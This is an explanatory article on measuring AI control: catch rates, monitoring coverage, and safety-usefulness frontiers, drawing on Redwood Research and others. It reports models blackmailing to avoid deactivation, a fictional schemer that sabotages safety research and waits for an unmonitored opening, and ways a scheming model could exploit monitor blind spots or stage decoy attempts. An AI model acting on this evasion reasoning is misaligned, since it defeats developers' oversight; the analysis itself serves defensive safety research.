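# Catch rates and safety-usefulness frontiers as measures of success in AI control and monitoring

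## What the two measures are

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to prevent a catastrophe even if an AI model is scheming, meaning that it is secretly working against its developer's safety measures. Researchers report success in two main forms. One is a catch rate, the share of a scheming model's harmful attempts that the developer catches. The other is a safety-usefulness frontier, a curve showing how much safety a developer can have at each level of useful work from the model. Both measures came into use with work published in 2023 and 2024 by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation.

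### Scheming and the control question

Definitions of scheming vary slightly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", where an aligned model is roughly one whose aims match what its developer intended. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (January 2024) defines it more narrowly, as choosing the actions most likely to let the model eventually seize power. The difference matters little for measurement, because a control test examines whether a model can get past the safety measures if it tries, whatever its ultimate goal.

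It would be simpler to find out whether a model is scheming and leave it switched off if so, but tests can sometimes find evidence of scheming and are much less able to rule it out. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming when they put leading models through controlled tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which covers the same work, warns that models increasingly recognise such tests as tests, which complicates the results. Good behaviour from a model that knows it is being tested is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* reaches a similar conclusion about searching for situations in which a model misbehaves. Such a search may well expose a schemer, but finding nothing does little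 to rule one out, and honest models make enough odd mistakes to make the results harder still to interpret.

Control researchers start by assuming that the model is scheming and ask how much harm it could do with the safety measures in place. This is mostly a question about ability, which testers know how to examine. A red team, which plays the attacker, looks for the best strategy a scheming model could follow, and the testers then estimate how often that strategy would lead to an unacceptable outcome. Redwood Research compares this to security at a careful company. The company cannot ensure that none of its employees works for an attacker, so it sets up access and checks so that a few who do cannot cause a disaster. Under this approach, scheming leads to catastrophe only if the developer fails to build a model that does not scheme and the controls around the model also fail.

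The evaluation organisation METR made the same division in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It treated motive (whether the agents might attempt something harmful) separately from opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards) and means (which harmful actions the agents were capable of). METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust.

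Redwood Research considers the control question only relatively easy. If a control test indicated that the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model was below 1%, Redwood would estimate the real chance at about 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed an attack or the model may have hidden its capabilities. Redwood also does not expect the approach to work for arbitrarily powerful models.

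### What counts as a catch

An attempt is one harmful action, or a connected series of actions, by a scheming model. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*, first posted in January 2024, gives the standard account of what it takes to catch such a model. Under its definition, developers have caught their model when they can point to situations where the model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not looking for chances to take them. The model must be the one they are using or are about to use. Catching a similar model trained in a similar way is enough for some purposes, such as general scientific study, but not for working out how to contain this one.

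In Redwood's example, an AI company is running three copies of one model. The first writes code with a subtle security hole. The second reviews the code and carefully avoids writing any test that would reveal the hole. The third triggers the hole and tries to use it to take over a computer in the data centre. A bug on its own could be an honest mistake, but the whole sequence is very hard to explain that way.

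The developer has to be "extremely confident", in Redwood Research's words, because of what it might do next. It might stop using the model, which is expensive if the alarm is false, take the evidence to other companies or a government, or run experiments on the behaviour it found. None of these works well if the harmful action may have been an accident. Redwood expects that reaching this level of confidence would take a huge investigation, built up from smaller ones, perhaps while the company has temporarily shut the model down. Hints from a model's psychology or internal workings can raise suspicion, but they don't count as a catch unless the developer can also point to specific harmful actions.

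Even a catch that meets this strict standard leaves a little doubt about whether the model was scheming, because it might have done harm on purpose for another reason. The standard is also hard to apply to gradual harm. If a model spoils research a little at a time, perhaps no single action is clearly deliberate, and the developer has to judge the pattern as a whole. Catch rates are easiest to interpret for distinct, clearly defined attempts, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers.

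An attempt can end in three ways: the developer catches it, it succeeds, or it fails and nobody notices. The third can happen when several copies of a model need to cooperate and a later copy fails to pick up what an earlier one began. It can also happen when a safeguard blocks an action as mildly suspicious and nobody looks into why the model tried it.

Redwood Research illustrates the difference with a hypothetical control test in which a red team plays a scheming model over a whole deployment. The developer catches the model before deployment in 30% of cases and during deployment in another 60%. In 9.5% the model neither succeeds nor gives itself away, and in the remaining 0.5% it escapes, which is Redwood's shorthand for any outcome of this kind that is hard to reverse. The developer therefore catches the model 90% of the time and avoids catastrophe 99.5% of the time. Redwood's text uses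 "caught" for the 99.5%, an easy slip because Redwood wants to stop a scheming model from causing a catastrophe before it is caught, so either outcome is acceptable, whether the model is caught or fails undetected. The 10% of cases in which the developer doesn't catch the model is twenty times the chance of catastrophe, so treating it as that chance would greatly overstate the danger. A developer who believed it caught 99.5% of schemers would be too confident of finding out that its model was one.

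To estimate the risk of using the model, which neither number measures, Redwood multiplies the chance of escape if the model is scheming by the chance that it is scheming. Control research addresses the first factor. In the same example, Redwood raises that factor from 0.5% to about 10% to allow for flaws in the test and for later attempts. With a 25% chance of scheming, the risk is 2.5%.

### Catch rates, flags and coverage

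*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how companies usually monitor the AI agents they run internally. A separate AI model, the monitor, reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags whatever looks suspicious. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do, so a flag is only the first step toward a possible catch. The monitoring is "offline", meaning that it happens after the agent has acted, so a developer may catch an attempt only after it has done its damage. Time to detection, which is the time between the start of a harmful action and the moment someone can respond to it, therefore matters too.

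The table covers one week at an imaginary company. Testers have hidden 20 staged attempts, each in a different transcript from that week, and there are no real attempts.

| | Count | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 1,000,000 | |
| Transcripts that the monitor reads | 950,000 | Coverage: 95% |
| Transcripts that the monitor flags | 1,000 | Flag rate: 0.1% |
| Harmless transcripts among those flagged | 984 | False positives: 984 |
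| Staged attempts | 20 | |
| Staged attempts that the monitor reads | 19 | |
| Staged attempts that the monitor flags | 16 | |
| Staged attempts that reviewers confirm as deliberate | 12 | Catch rate: 60%; miss rate: 40% |

Coverage is the share of the model's activity that the monitor sees. The flag rate is the share of all activity that the monitor flags as suspicious, and a false positive is a piece of harmless activity that it flags. The catch rate is the share of attempts that the developer catches, and the miss rate is the share that the developer misses, whether or not those attempts succeed.

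The company in the table misses attempts at every stage. The monitor never reads the transcript containing one attempt and fails to flag three more, and the reviewers dismiss four as accidents or leave them unresolved. The monitor flagged 16 of the 19 attempts it read, or 84%, but reporting only that figure would greatly overstate how well the company catches attempts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) separates coverage from the monitor's accuracy for this sort of reason. A company may exempt some activity from monitoring, its sorting rules may send risky activity to a weaker monitor, or its records may be incomplete, and a more accurate monitor would fix none of these problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the whole chain by having testers plant flaws and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Dividing that count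 by the number of flaws planted gives a miss rate.

The table assumes that people review every flag, but in practice they may review only a small fraction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites one company whose monitoring flags one to two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. About 50 of those, one in 2,000, go on to human review. The rest are filtered out automatically, so no person sees any real attempts among them.

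A company can count coverage and the flag rate from its own logs, but it can't calculate a catch rate that way, because outside a test nobody knows how many attempts there were. A year without a catch is equally consistent with a model that never attempted anything and a monitoring system that misses everything. Measuring a catch rate therefore requires staged attempts, and the rate always refers to a stated set of attempts. GovAI points out that rates from staged attacks are informative only if those attacks resemble real ones. A catch rate also describes a single attempt, so a model that can try repeatedly may get through even when the rate is high.

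### The safety-usefulness frontier

A developer could raise its catch rate by having people study every action of every agent, but the agents would lose most of their usefulness. Switching the model off would be even safer, but would leave no usefulness at all. The safety-usefulness frontier accounts for this loss, which a catch rate alone does not reflect.

In control research, safety usually means the probability that no catastrophe happens given that the model is scheming, and usefulness means the value the developer gets from the model given that it is not. The definitions assume different conditions because the developer doesn't know whether the model is scheming. If it is, the danger of catastrophe outweighs any good work it does. If it is not, the safety measures provide no protection against scheming and reduce the model's value to the developer. Other definitions are also used, such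 as usefulness as the speed of the developer's progress. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a 2024 discussion of Redwood's agenda, puts safety first among its aims and usefulness second.

A safety-usefulness graph has usefulness along the bottom and safety up the side, and each point is one way of running the model. In this example, the figures are invented, and usefulness is a percentage of what the developer would get with no checks. Leaving the model switched off scores 100% for safety and 0% for usefulness. Having people check every action scores 99% and 30%. With a monitor, and people checking only what it flags, the scores are 95% and 85%. With no checks they are 60% and 100%. A fifth option, in which people check a random tenth of all actions, scores 80% and 70%. Both scores are lower than with the monitor, so no developer has a reason to choose it. The other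 four options make up the frontier. For each of them, any option that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other. On the graph they form a line that falls from the upper left to the lower right, with the random checks below it.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two ways a developer can become safer and treats them as separate goals for people who care about safety. The first is to use better techniques, which push the frontier outwards. If someone builds a monitor that scores 97% for safety at the same 85% usefulness, the developer gains two points of safety without losing any usefulness. The second is to stay on the existing frontier and give up more usefulness, which Redwood calls a larger safety budget. For instance, moving from the original monitor to checks on every action adds four points of safety but loses 55 points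 of usefulness.

### Target values, and two ways to read progress

Both measures produce numbers. To interpret a number such as a 60% catch rate, readers also need to know which value would be enough, and whether getting closer to that value counts as progress or only reaching it does.

The target value is the level that would count as sufficient. Suppose the target is a catch rate of 99% and a developer improves from 60% to 80%. On a graded reading, every improvement counts as progress, and this one is large because the developer now misses half as many attempts. On a threshold reading, the developer succeeds only by passing the target, so it fails at both 60% and 80%.

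The threshold reading is natural when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers adopt safety cases, which are already common in aviation and nuclear power. In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers typically prepare one before a major step such as releasing a model. Redwood Research's early work also uses a threshold. A set of safety measures has what Redwood calls the control property if a scheming model could not find and carry out a plan with more than "a small probability" of an unacceptable outcome, though the definition does not quantify "small".

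Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) takes the cautious standard behind most talk of safety cases to mean a chance below 1% that a developer's models escape in their first year of use, and below 5% if a model tries fairly hard to get past the safety measures. (The two limits are consistent if the chance that a model tries is about one in five.) Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, doubts that developers under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this standard. So he also imagines a company in a hurry that takes the risk of scheming lightly, where ten worried employees have a little computing power and can introduce only safety measures that need few resources and don't disrupt other people's work. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially. If they cut the chance that a scheming model escapes from 40% to 30%, their work would be well worth doing, even though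 the company would still be far above the 5% limit.

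## What a catch rate implies about risk

A developer has to turn the catch rate for one attempt into a risk for the whole deployment to judge whether a model is safe to use. In an example from Redwood Research, the developer has a 99% chance of catching each attempt by a scheming model, and the model escapes if it isn't caught. The total risk from this model could be 1%, 2% or 63%, depending on what happens after a catch.

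### Repeated attempts

If the developer shuts the model down after the first catch, the model gets only one attempt, because every attempt in this example ends in either an escape or a catch. The total risk is 1% if the model is sure to try, and lower if it might never try.

Now suppose the developer keeps using the model and changes nothing, and the model makes 100 attempts. If the developer has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, its chance of catching all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one escape. Redwood considers this unacceptable and concludes that control measures alone are not enough for a developer that keeps using a model after catching it.

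The 2% figure comes from a developer that keeps using the model but learns from each catch. Redwood imagines that every catch halves the model's chance of succeeding next time. The chances are then 1% for the first attempt, 0.5% for the second, 0.25% for the third and so on, and they add up to 2% however many attempts the model makes. (The exact total is 1.99%, because the model only gets a second attempt if the first one fails.)

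If the catch rate is r and nothing changes between attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − rⁿ. The table applies this formula to four catch rates.

| Catch rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

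For a single attempt, each percentage point added to the catch rate lowers the risk by one percentage point, whatever the starting rate. It therefore makes sense to treat the catch rate as a matter of degree.

With 100 attempts, the graph looks more like a cliff. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% still leaves at least one success practically certain. Raising it from 90% to 95% only lowers the risk to 99.4%, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% lowers the risk from 63% to 9.5%. The steepness of the curve is n × rⁿ⁻¹, which stays close to zero until r is close to 1 and then climbs towards n. With 100 attempts, the last small improvements in the catch rate reduce the risk by almost 100 times as much as they would with one attempt.

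This sharp drop in risk can make a threshold seem natural for repeated attempts, but where the drop occurs depends on how often the model tries, which nobody knows in advance. The risk of at least one miss falls to 50% at a catch rate of about 93% for 10 attempts, 99.3% for 100 and 99.93% for 1,000. Once misses are rare enough, the risk is roughly the number of attempts times the miss rate, so cutting the miss rate to a tenth cuts the risk to about a tenth. Progress in this range is therefore gradual when measured in ratios rather than percentage points.

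The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if the monitor has a blind spot. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, and the monitor always catches 99 of them and always misses the other. Its catch rate on an attack chosen at random is 99%. A model that picks one kind at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of escaping. A model that tries each kind once is certain to escape, and one that knows about the blind spot escapes on its first attempt. So even with a fixed number of attempts, a 99% catch rate is compatible with almost any total risk.

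The 63% figure assumes that the developer changes nothing after catching the model. If the model has a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt and can keep trying, the developer will catch it 99 times on average before the first escape. A real company may or may not stop after the first catch, but one that changed nothing after dozens of catches would be ignoring a great deal of evidence.

Frequent attempts may also expose the model early. In another of Redwood's examples, a model makes 1,000 attempts over a deployment and cannot tell early in the deployment from late, and the developer carefully checks everything in the first 0.25%. The chance that at least one attempt falls in that part is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or 92%, although the checkers might still miss it. The chance would be 22% with 100 attempts and 2.5% with 10. Careful checking at the start therefore protects much better against a schemer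 that makes frequent attempts than against one that makes few. Redwood adds that a low rate of attempts so far is weak evidence about the future, because the model's circumstances may change.

### Attempts that fail unnoticed

The 99% example leaves out attempts that fail without anyone noticing. These attempts do no harm themselves, but they affect the total risk because the model is still running and can try again.

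Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. The chance that it fails unnoticed is f = 1 − s − c. The model can succeed on its first attempt, with probability s. It can also fail unnoticed once and then succeed, with probability f × s, or fail unnoticed twice and then succeed, with probability f² × s, and so on. If the model keeps trying until it either succeeds or gives itself away, its chance of succeeding before a catch is

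s + fs + f²s + … = s / (1 − f) = s / (s + c).

The total risk depends only on how s compares with c. The chance of failing unnoticed does not affect it, because such failures only delay the outcome.

| Chance of success per attempt (s) | Chance of a catch per attempt (c) | Chance of failing unnoticed | Chance of success before a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
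| 0.5% | 9% | 90.5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 18% | 81% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 94.5% | 18.2% |

An attempt has a 1% chance of success in both of the first two rows, but the total risk is ten times as high in the second row because the model can usually try again after a failure. A developer who knew only that 99% of attempts fail could not tell these two situations apart.

Starting from the second row, the developer can lower the total risk equally by halving the chance of success (third row) or by doubling the chance of a catch (fourth row). In the last row, a safeguard blocks half of the attempts that people would otherwise have investigated, and nobody investigates the blocked attempts. Every attempt appears to be under control, and each is as likely to fail as before, but the total risk rises from 10% to 18%.

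These totals assume that the model has time for many attempts. If the deployment ends after n attempts, the chance of success is s/(s + c) multiplied by 1 − fⁿ. With the numbers in the second row and only five attempts, that chance is about 4%, and by far the most likely result is neither a success nor a catch.

So far one catch has been enough to stop the model. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers a developer that keeps using a model even when it knows the model is scheming, perhaps because it thinks that stopping would be more dangerous. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is then a product:

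P(safety) = P₀ × P₁ × P₂ × …

P₀ is the chance that the developer catches an attempt before one succeeds, when it has no earlier examples to learn from. P₁ is the same chance once it has one example, P₂ once it has two, and so on. If the developer learns nothing, every factor equals c/(s + c). In that case, a developer with a 99% catch rate that stops only after 30 catches has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its risk is 26%, compared with 1% for a developer that stops after the first catch.

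Redwood suspects that learning would keep the extra risk much lower. It guesses that continuing after the first catch adds one to five times the risk the developer ran before that catch. If that earlier risk was 1%, the total would be between 2% and 6%. The example in which each catch halves the model's chances is at the bottom of this range, since it adds a second 1% to the first. At the top of the range, the developer learns much more slowly, and each catch reduces the model's chances by only about a sixth.

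The case for optimism is that a real attempt gives the developer data to train its monitors on and may reveal security holes that it can close. Redwood expects that between 10 and 1,000 catches would provide enough data to remove most of the risk from escape attempts. The first few factors in the product matter most because the developer has the fewest examples then. The factors could also get worse. A model that finds out about a catch may start attacking more often, since it no longer has a reputation to protect. It might also stage clumsy attempts so that the developer strengthens the wrong defences or becomes overconfident.

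### From a test result to an estimate of risk

A catch rate for a whole deployment already accounts for repeated attempts, so it should not be compounded like a catch rate for a single attempt. In Redwood's hypothetical control test, each run covers a whole deployment with all its attempts. The AI is caught in 90% of runs and escapes in 0.5%, so the risk of an escape during the deployment is 0.5%. Treating the 99.5% of runs without an escape as a catch rate for one attempt, and compounding it over 100 attempts, would wrongly give a risk of 39%.

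The risk over longer deployments is somewhat uncertain because 9.5% of runs end with neither an escape nor a catch. If these runs continued and eventually split between escapes and catches in the same proportions as the others, the risk of escape would be 0.5/(0.5 + 90), or 0.55%. If they all ended in escapes, it would be 10%. This test can't determine which figure is closer, because a model that has stayed hidden for a whole deployment may be more careful than the ones the developer caught.

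The difference between 90% and 99.5% also affects what a developer can conclude when it catches nothing during a deployment. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 25% chance that its model is scheming. With a 90% catch rate, it would catch nothing 10% of the time if the model were scheming and every time if the model were honest, so by Bayes' rule its estimate should fall to about 3%. A developer that used 99.5% by mistake would calculate 0.2%.

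Redwood raises the 0.5% to about 10% in two steps. It first raises the chance of an escape before the first catch to 5% because of doubts about the test. It then doubles that figure to allow for escapes after a catch, even though the developer would probably have improved its safeguards by then or might have shut the model down.

In the example, the developer then catches an attempt and investigates it, finding that several safeguards would each have stopped it and that the red team had not overlooked any obvious strategy. This makes the original test more credible, so the estimated chance of an escape before the next catch falls from 5% to 2% with the same safeguards. Improving the safeguards lowers it to 1%, and including the risk after further catches raises the total to 2%. The developer now knows that the model is scheming, so the 25% chance of scheming that kept the earlier risk down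 to 2.5% no longer applies.

| | Before the catch | After the catch |
|---|---|---|
| Escape before the next catch, if the model is scheming | 5% | 1% |
| Escape at any time, if the model is scheming | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that the model is scheming | 25% | 100% |
| Overall risk of escape | 2.5% | 2% |

In this example, proof of scheming makes the model less risky to use. Redwood thinks this is quite plausible in practice, but it depends heavily on the numbers. The chance that the model is scheming has gone up fourfold, so the overall risk falls only if the chance that a schemer escapes drops below a quarter of its earlier value. Here it drops to a fifth. If it had dropped only from 10% to 4%, the overall risk would have risen from 2.5% to 4%.

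The risk also depends on the starting estimate. Redwood elsewhere imagines a developer that lowers its estimate of scheming from 25% to 10% after seeing some evidence. That developer's risk would be 1% before the catch and 2% after the same investigation and improvements. Redwood acknowledges that its story is optimistic. The investigation might instead show that the attempt came very close to working, in which case the developer should shut the model down.

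The largest step in the calculation, from 0.5% to 5%, rests on judgement. How a developer thinks about that step determines how much a better test result is worth. Suppose a new monitor reduces the measured escape rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the developer believes that such tests understate the risk by a factor of ten, its estimate falls from 5% to 1%. But it may instead believe that the test is roughly accurate unless the red team has missed something decisive, in which case a schemer would certainly escape. A chance of about 4.5% of such a miss would account for the original 5%. The new monitor would then lower the estimate only to 4.6%, and the developer would gain more from a better red team than from lowering the measured rate further.

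### Whether the model tries at all

A scheming model can decide not to make an attempt, and a high catch rate may be one reason for it to hold back. Let G be what the model would gain by succeeding and L what it would lose if the developer caught it, both compared with continuing to behave well. Assume that failing unnoticed costs it nothing. A model that weighs expected gains against expected losses will make an attempt only if

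s × G > c × L.

With a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of being caught, the gain has to be more than 99 times the loss. If the chance of success is still 1% but the chance of being caught is 9%, and the other 90% of attempts fail unnoticed, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. The same condition applies to a model that intends to keep trying until it succeeds or the developer catches it. Its chance of eventually succeeding is s/(s + c) and its chance of being caught is c/(s + c), and dividing both sides of the inequality by s + c doesn't change the condition.

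Unlike the curve for 100 attempts, this condition creates a true threshold. If a model would gain 50 times as much from success as it would lose from being caught, and every attempt ends in one or the other, it is just willing to try at a catch rate of 98% but not at 99%. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 98% would therefore not deter it, while raising it one more point would stop all attempts.

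However, a developer doesn't know where this threshold lies. If it thinks that many different ratios of gain to loss are possible, any increase in the catch rate might be the one that deters the model, so each increase slightly lowers the expected number of attempts.

The idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Gary Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. In his formula, offenders receive the proceeds of the crime whether or not they are convicted, and conviction adds a penalty. The version for AI models differs slightly because a model gains nothing if the developer stops it in time.

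Becker showed that for offenders who are indifferent to risk, only the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment matters. A government could halve the probability, double the punishment and expect the same amount of crime, while spending less on police and courts. AI developers have much less room to make this trade. They can shut a model down or retrain it, but it is hard to see how they could make the punishment twice as severe. They have more control over the chance of catching the model.

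The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to AI systems. In his account, a model's choice depends on its chance of success, how much it wants the power it would get, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved. He compares it to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeded, she would have to abandon her old life and go on the run, which makes the money worth less to her. If she failed, she might go to prison, or the theft might just not work and nobody would find out. Whether she tries also depends on how much she likes her job and whether she minds stealing.

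The gains and losses are much harder to estimate for a scheming model than for the employee, and there are reasons to worry that the loss could be close to zero. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a model that wants to make paperclips. If it openly pursued that goal, its developer would quickly modify it or shut it down, so it gains almost nothing it wants by behaving well and loses very little if a rebellion fails. A 99% catch rate would give the developer a 99% chance of stopping the first attempt, but it would not deter the model from trying.

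People disagree on how much a misaligned model would have to lose. In the discussion below *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one commenter puts the value of the best harmless option very close to zero, because the model's values would hardly overlap with ours and humans would struggle to make credible promises to share the future with it. Another replies that a model might do well through trade and compromise, so taking over could leave it worse off even if it were easy. Carlsmith, quoting his 2021 report in the same discussion, suggests that a model might refrain from deception if it knew it would be caught and that this would set back its goals. All three positions are compatible with the inequality but differ on the size of L, which a catch rate gives no information about.

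A model's attitude to risk can matter even more than how much it stands to gain. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a model with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the model values resources in proportion to their amount, the developer would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. But if extra resources quickly lose their value to the model, it would prefer a 51% chance of receiving about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling everything. With a much milder version of the same attitude, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million. So two models with the same chance of success could need very different incentives to behave.

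Asking the model would not settle the matter. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that humans and AI systems both have private information about their abilities and attitudes to risk, and reasons to misrepresent it in a negotiation. For example, a model that hopes to be paid for good behaviour might exaggerate how tempted it is to rebel, while one that hopes for less supervision might understate it.

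Deterrence depends on the model's own estimates of s and c. If it overestimates its chances, it may make an attempt that a better-informed schemer would avoid and that the developer will probably catch. It may also behave well under safeguards that would not have stopped it, if it overestimates the monitoring.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* gives some evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour. In its experiment, a model learns that it faces deactivation and could blackmail the person making the decision. The researchers told three models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1, that the chance of an audit was 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. Harmful behaviour fell as the stated chance rose, by 18 to 49 percentage points depending on the model. Telling the models that their actions would harm others, for instance by causing layoffs on the engineering team, had no consistent effect.

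This supports the part of the condition about the chance of a catch. It offers little support for the rest, since the experiment did not measure what the models stood to gain or lose, and an audit does not necessarily lead to a catch. The models tested are also well behind current models, and none of them is known to be a schemer with long-term plans. A capable schemer might look for its own evidence about the monitoring instead of accepting a number in its instructions.

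A model that can be deterred by the risk of being caught will also make its attempts where that risk is lowest, so its real attempts may be much harder to catch than a typical staged one. Suppose a model could attack in 100 situations. The developer is certain to catch it in 99 of them, and in the last it has a 50% chance of succeeding. Testers who stage equally many attempts in each situation would measure a catch rate of 99.5%, but a scheming model that can recognise the last situation and wait for it has a 50% chance of succeeding.

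Redwood describes similar patience in a fictional story set in 2028. A scheming model called CoCo-Q finds several security holes in its data centre but decides that none is promising enough to risk getting caught. It never tries to take over, although it quietly sabotages some safety research. Its developer doesn't discover that it is scheming and deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned. That deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover.

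## What a safety-usefulness frontier can and cannot rank

Unlike a catch rate, a safety-usefulness frontier reflects the usefulness lost to safety measures. But it often isn't enough to determine which of two sets of measures is better, because that also depends on what the axes stand for and how much usefulness the developer would give up for more safety.

### What the axes stand for

Redwood Research has used several definitions of safety and usefulness. In one pair, safety is the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people cause no catastrophe. This pair suits a developer that expects its AI to help prevent disasters elsewhere, perhaps by keeping the developer ahead of a reckless competitor. Because both axes are probabilities of avoiding a catastrophe, a developer that considers the two kinds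 equally bad should give up at most about one percentage point of usefulness for each percentage point of safety it gains.

Redwood also measures usefulness as speed, the developer's rate of progress relative to what it would be if the developer ignored the risk from its own AI. Speed is easier to estimate than the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe, but it is harder to weigh against safety. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its competitor and its safety measures slow it by 20%. If the remaining work would take one year at full speed, it now takes 15 months, and the lead shrinks to nine months. If the remaining work would take four years, it now takes five, and the lead disappears. To weigh the slowdown against the added safety, the developer needs a model of how delay affects risk.

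Control research usually defines safety on the assumption that the model is scheming and usefulness on the assumption that it is not. Strictly, both are expected values, but Redwood simplifies safety to the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. Neither axis includes the probability that the model is scheming, so the developer has to account for it when trading safety against usefulness.

Let p be the probability of scheming, S the safety score and U the usefulness score, both between 0 and 1. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, as a multiple of what the model would be worth with no safety measures. The expected value of using the model is then

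(1 − p) × U − p × L × (1 − S).

An extra point of safety adds p × L and an extra point of usefulness adds 1 − p. One point of safety is therefore worth

w = L × p / (1 − p)

points of usefulness. If a catastrophe would cost 12 times what the model is worth, a point of safety is worth three points of usefulness when the chance of scheming is 20%, but only half a point when it is 4%. Two developers with the same values and the same frontier can reasonably choose different points on it because they disagree about p.

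The definition of safety also changes the score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of scheming, and a schemer would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time. Control research measures safety assuming the model is scheming, so the score is 80%. If safety instead means the overall chance that scheming doesn't lead to a catastrophe, the score is 98%. Scores under the two definitions can't be compared on the same graph.

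### When two curves cross

Suppose a developer is choosing between two control methods, A and B, and can run each with light or heavy checks. The table gives invented scores out of 100. The last two columns add the safety and usefulness scores, first with equal weights and then with safety weighted four times as heavily.

| Option | Usefulness | Safety | Equal weights | Safety weighted four to one |
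|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, light checks | 90 | 80 | 170 | 410 |
| A, heavy checks | 70 | 95 | 165 | 450 |
| B, light checks | 85 | 90 | 175 | 445 |
| B, heavy checks | 60 | 93 | 153 | 432 |

The lines joining each method's two points cross at a usefulness of about 75. At the same usefulness, A is safer below that point and B is safer from there up to 85. Above 85, only A reaches that level of usefulness.

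The frontier alone rules out one option, B with heavy checks, because A with heavy checks is both safer and more useful. This holds whatever the developer values. In each of the other five pairs of options, the safer one is less useful.

A safety target or a set of weights can settle the choice. If the developer needs a safety score of at least 90, B with light checks is the most useful option that qualifies. If it needs at least 95, only A with heavy checks qualifies. B with light checks has the highest total when safety and usefulness are weighted equally, and A with heavy checks has the highest when safety counts four times as much.

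More generally, A with light checks is best if a point of safety is worth less than half a point of usefulness, B with light checks is best if it is worth between half a point and three points, and A with heavy checks is best if it is worth more than three. With the loss of 12 used earlier, those thresholds correspond to a 4% and a 20% chance of scheming. Neither method has the better frontier overall, because A is better for developers who are either nearly sure their model is honest or quite worried that it isn't, and B is better for those in between.

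A loss of 12 is far too low for a global catastrophe. If the loss were 1,000 times the model's value, the developer should choose A with heavy checks once the chance of scheming passed about 0.3%, and switch the model off once it passed about 1.4%. These thresholds assume that going without the model is safe. If doing so would let a competitor cause a disaster, usefulness is worth much more than its value in the formula, and the comparison between acting and holding back becomes more appropriate.

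The best choice depends on p, and Redwood points out that better evidence about the relative importance of different risks improves the trade-off between them. Suppose the loss is 12 and the developer considers a 2% and a 25% chance of scheming equally likely. Without further evidence, it should choose B with light checks. If it could find out which figure was right, it would choose A with light checks at 2% and A with heavy checks at 25%. Finding out would add about three points of usefulness on average, without any change to either method.

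Researchers have the same difficulty comparing classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as fraudulent and honest. They plot the share of fraud that a program catches against the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett show three classifiers, each of which is best at a different limit on false alarms. They conclude that one classifier can be called better only if it dominates over the whole range.

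The exchange rate between the catch rate and the false alarm rate also depends on how common fraud is and how costly each error is. Suppose honest cases outnumber fraudulent ones five to one. If a missed fraud and a false alarm are equally costly, a classifier has to catch five more percentage points of fraud to make up for one more point of false alarms. If a missed fraud is 25 times as costly, it has to catch only a fifth of a point more.

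Provost and Fawcett also show that some classifiers are never the best choice at any exchange rate, even though no single rival dominates them. The same can happen with control methods. If an option with usefulness 80 and safety 91 were added to the table, nothing would dominate it. But B with light checks has a higher total if a point of safety is worth less than five points of usefulness, and A with heavy checks has a higher total if it is worth more than two and a half, so at least one of them is better than the new option at any exchange rate. With a safety target of 91, though, the new option is the best available.

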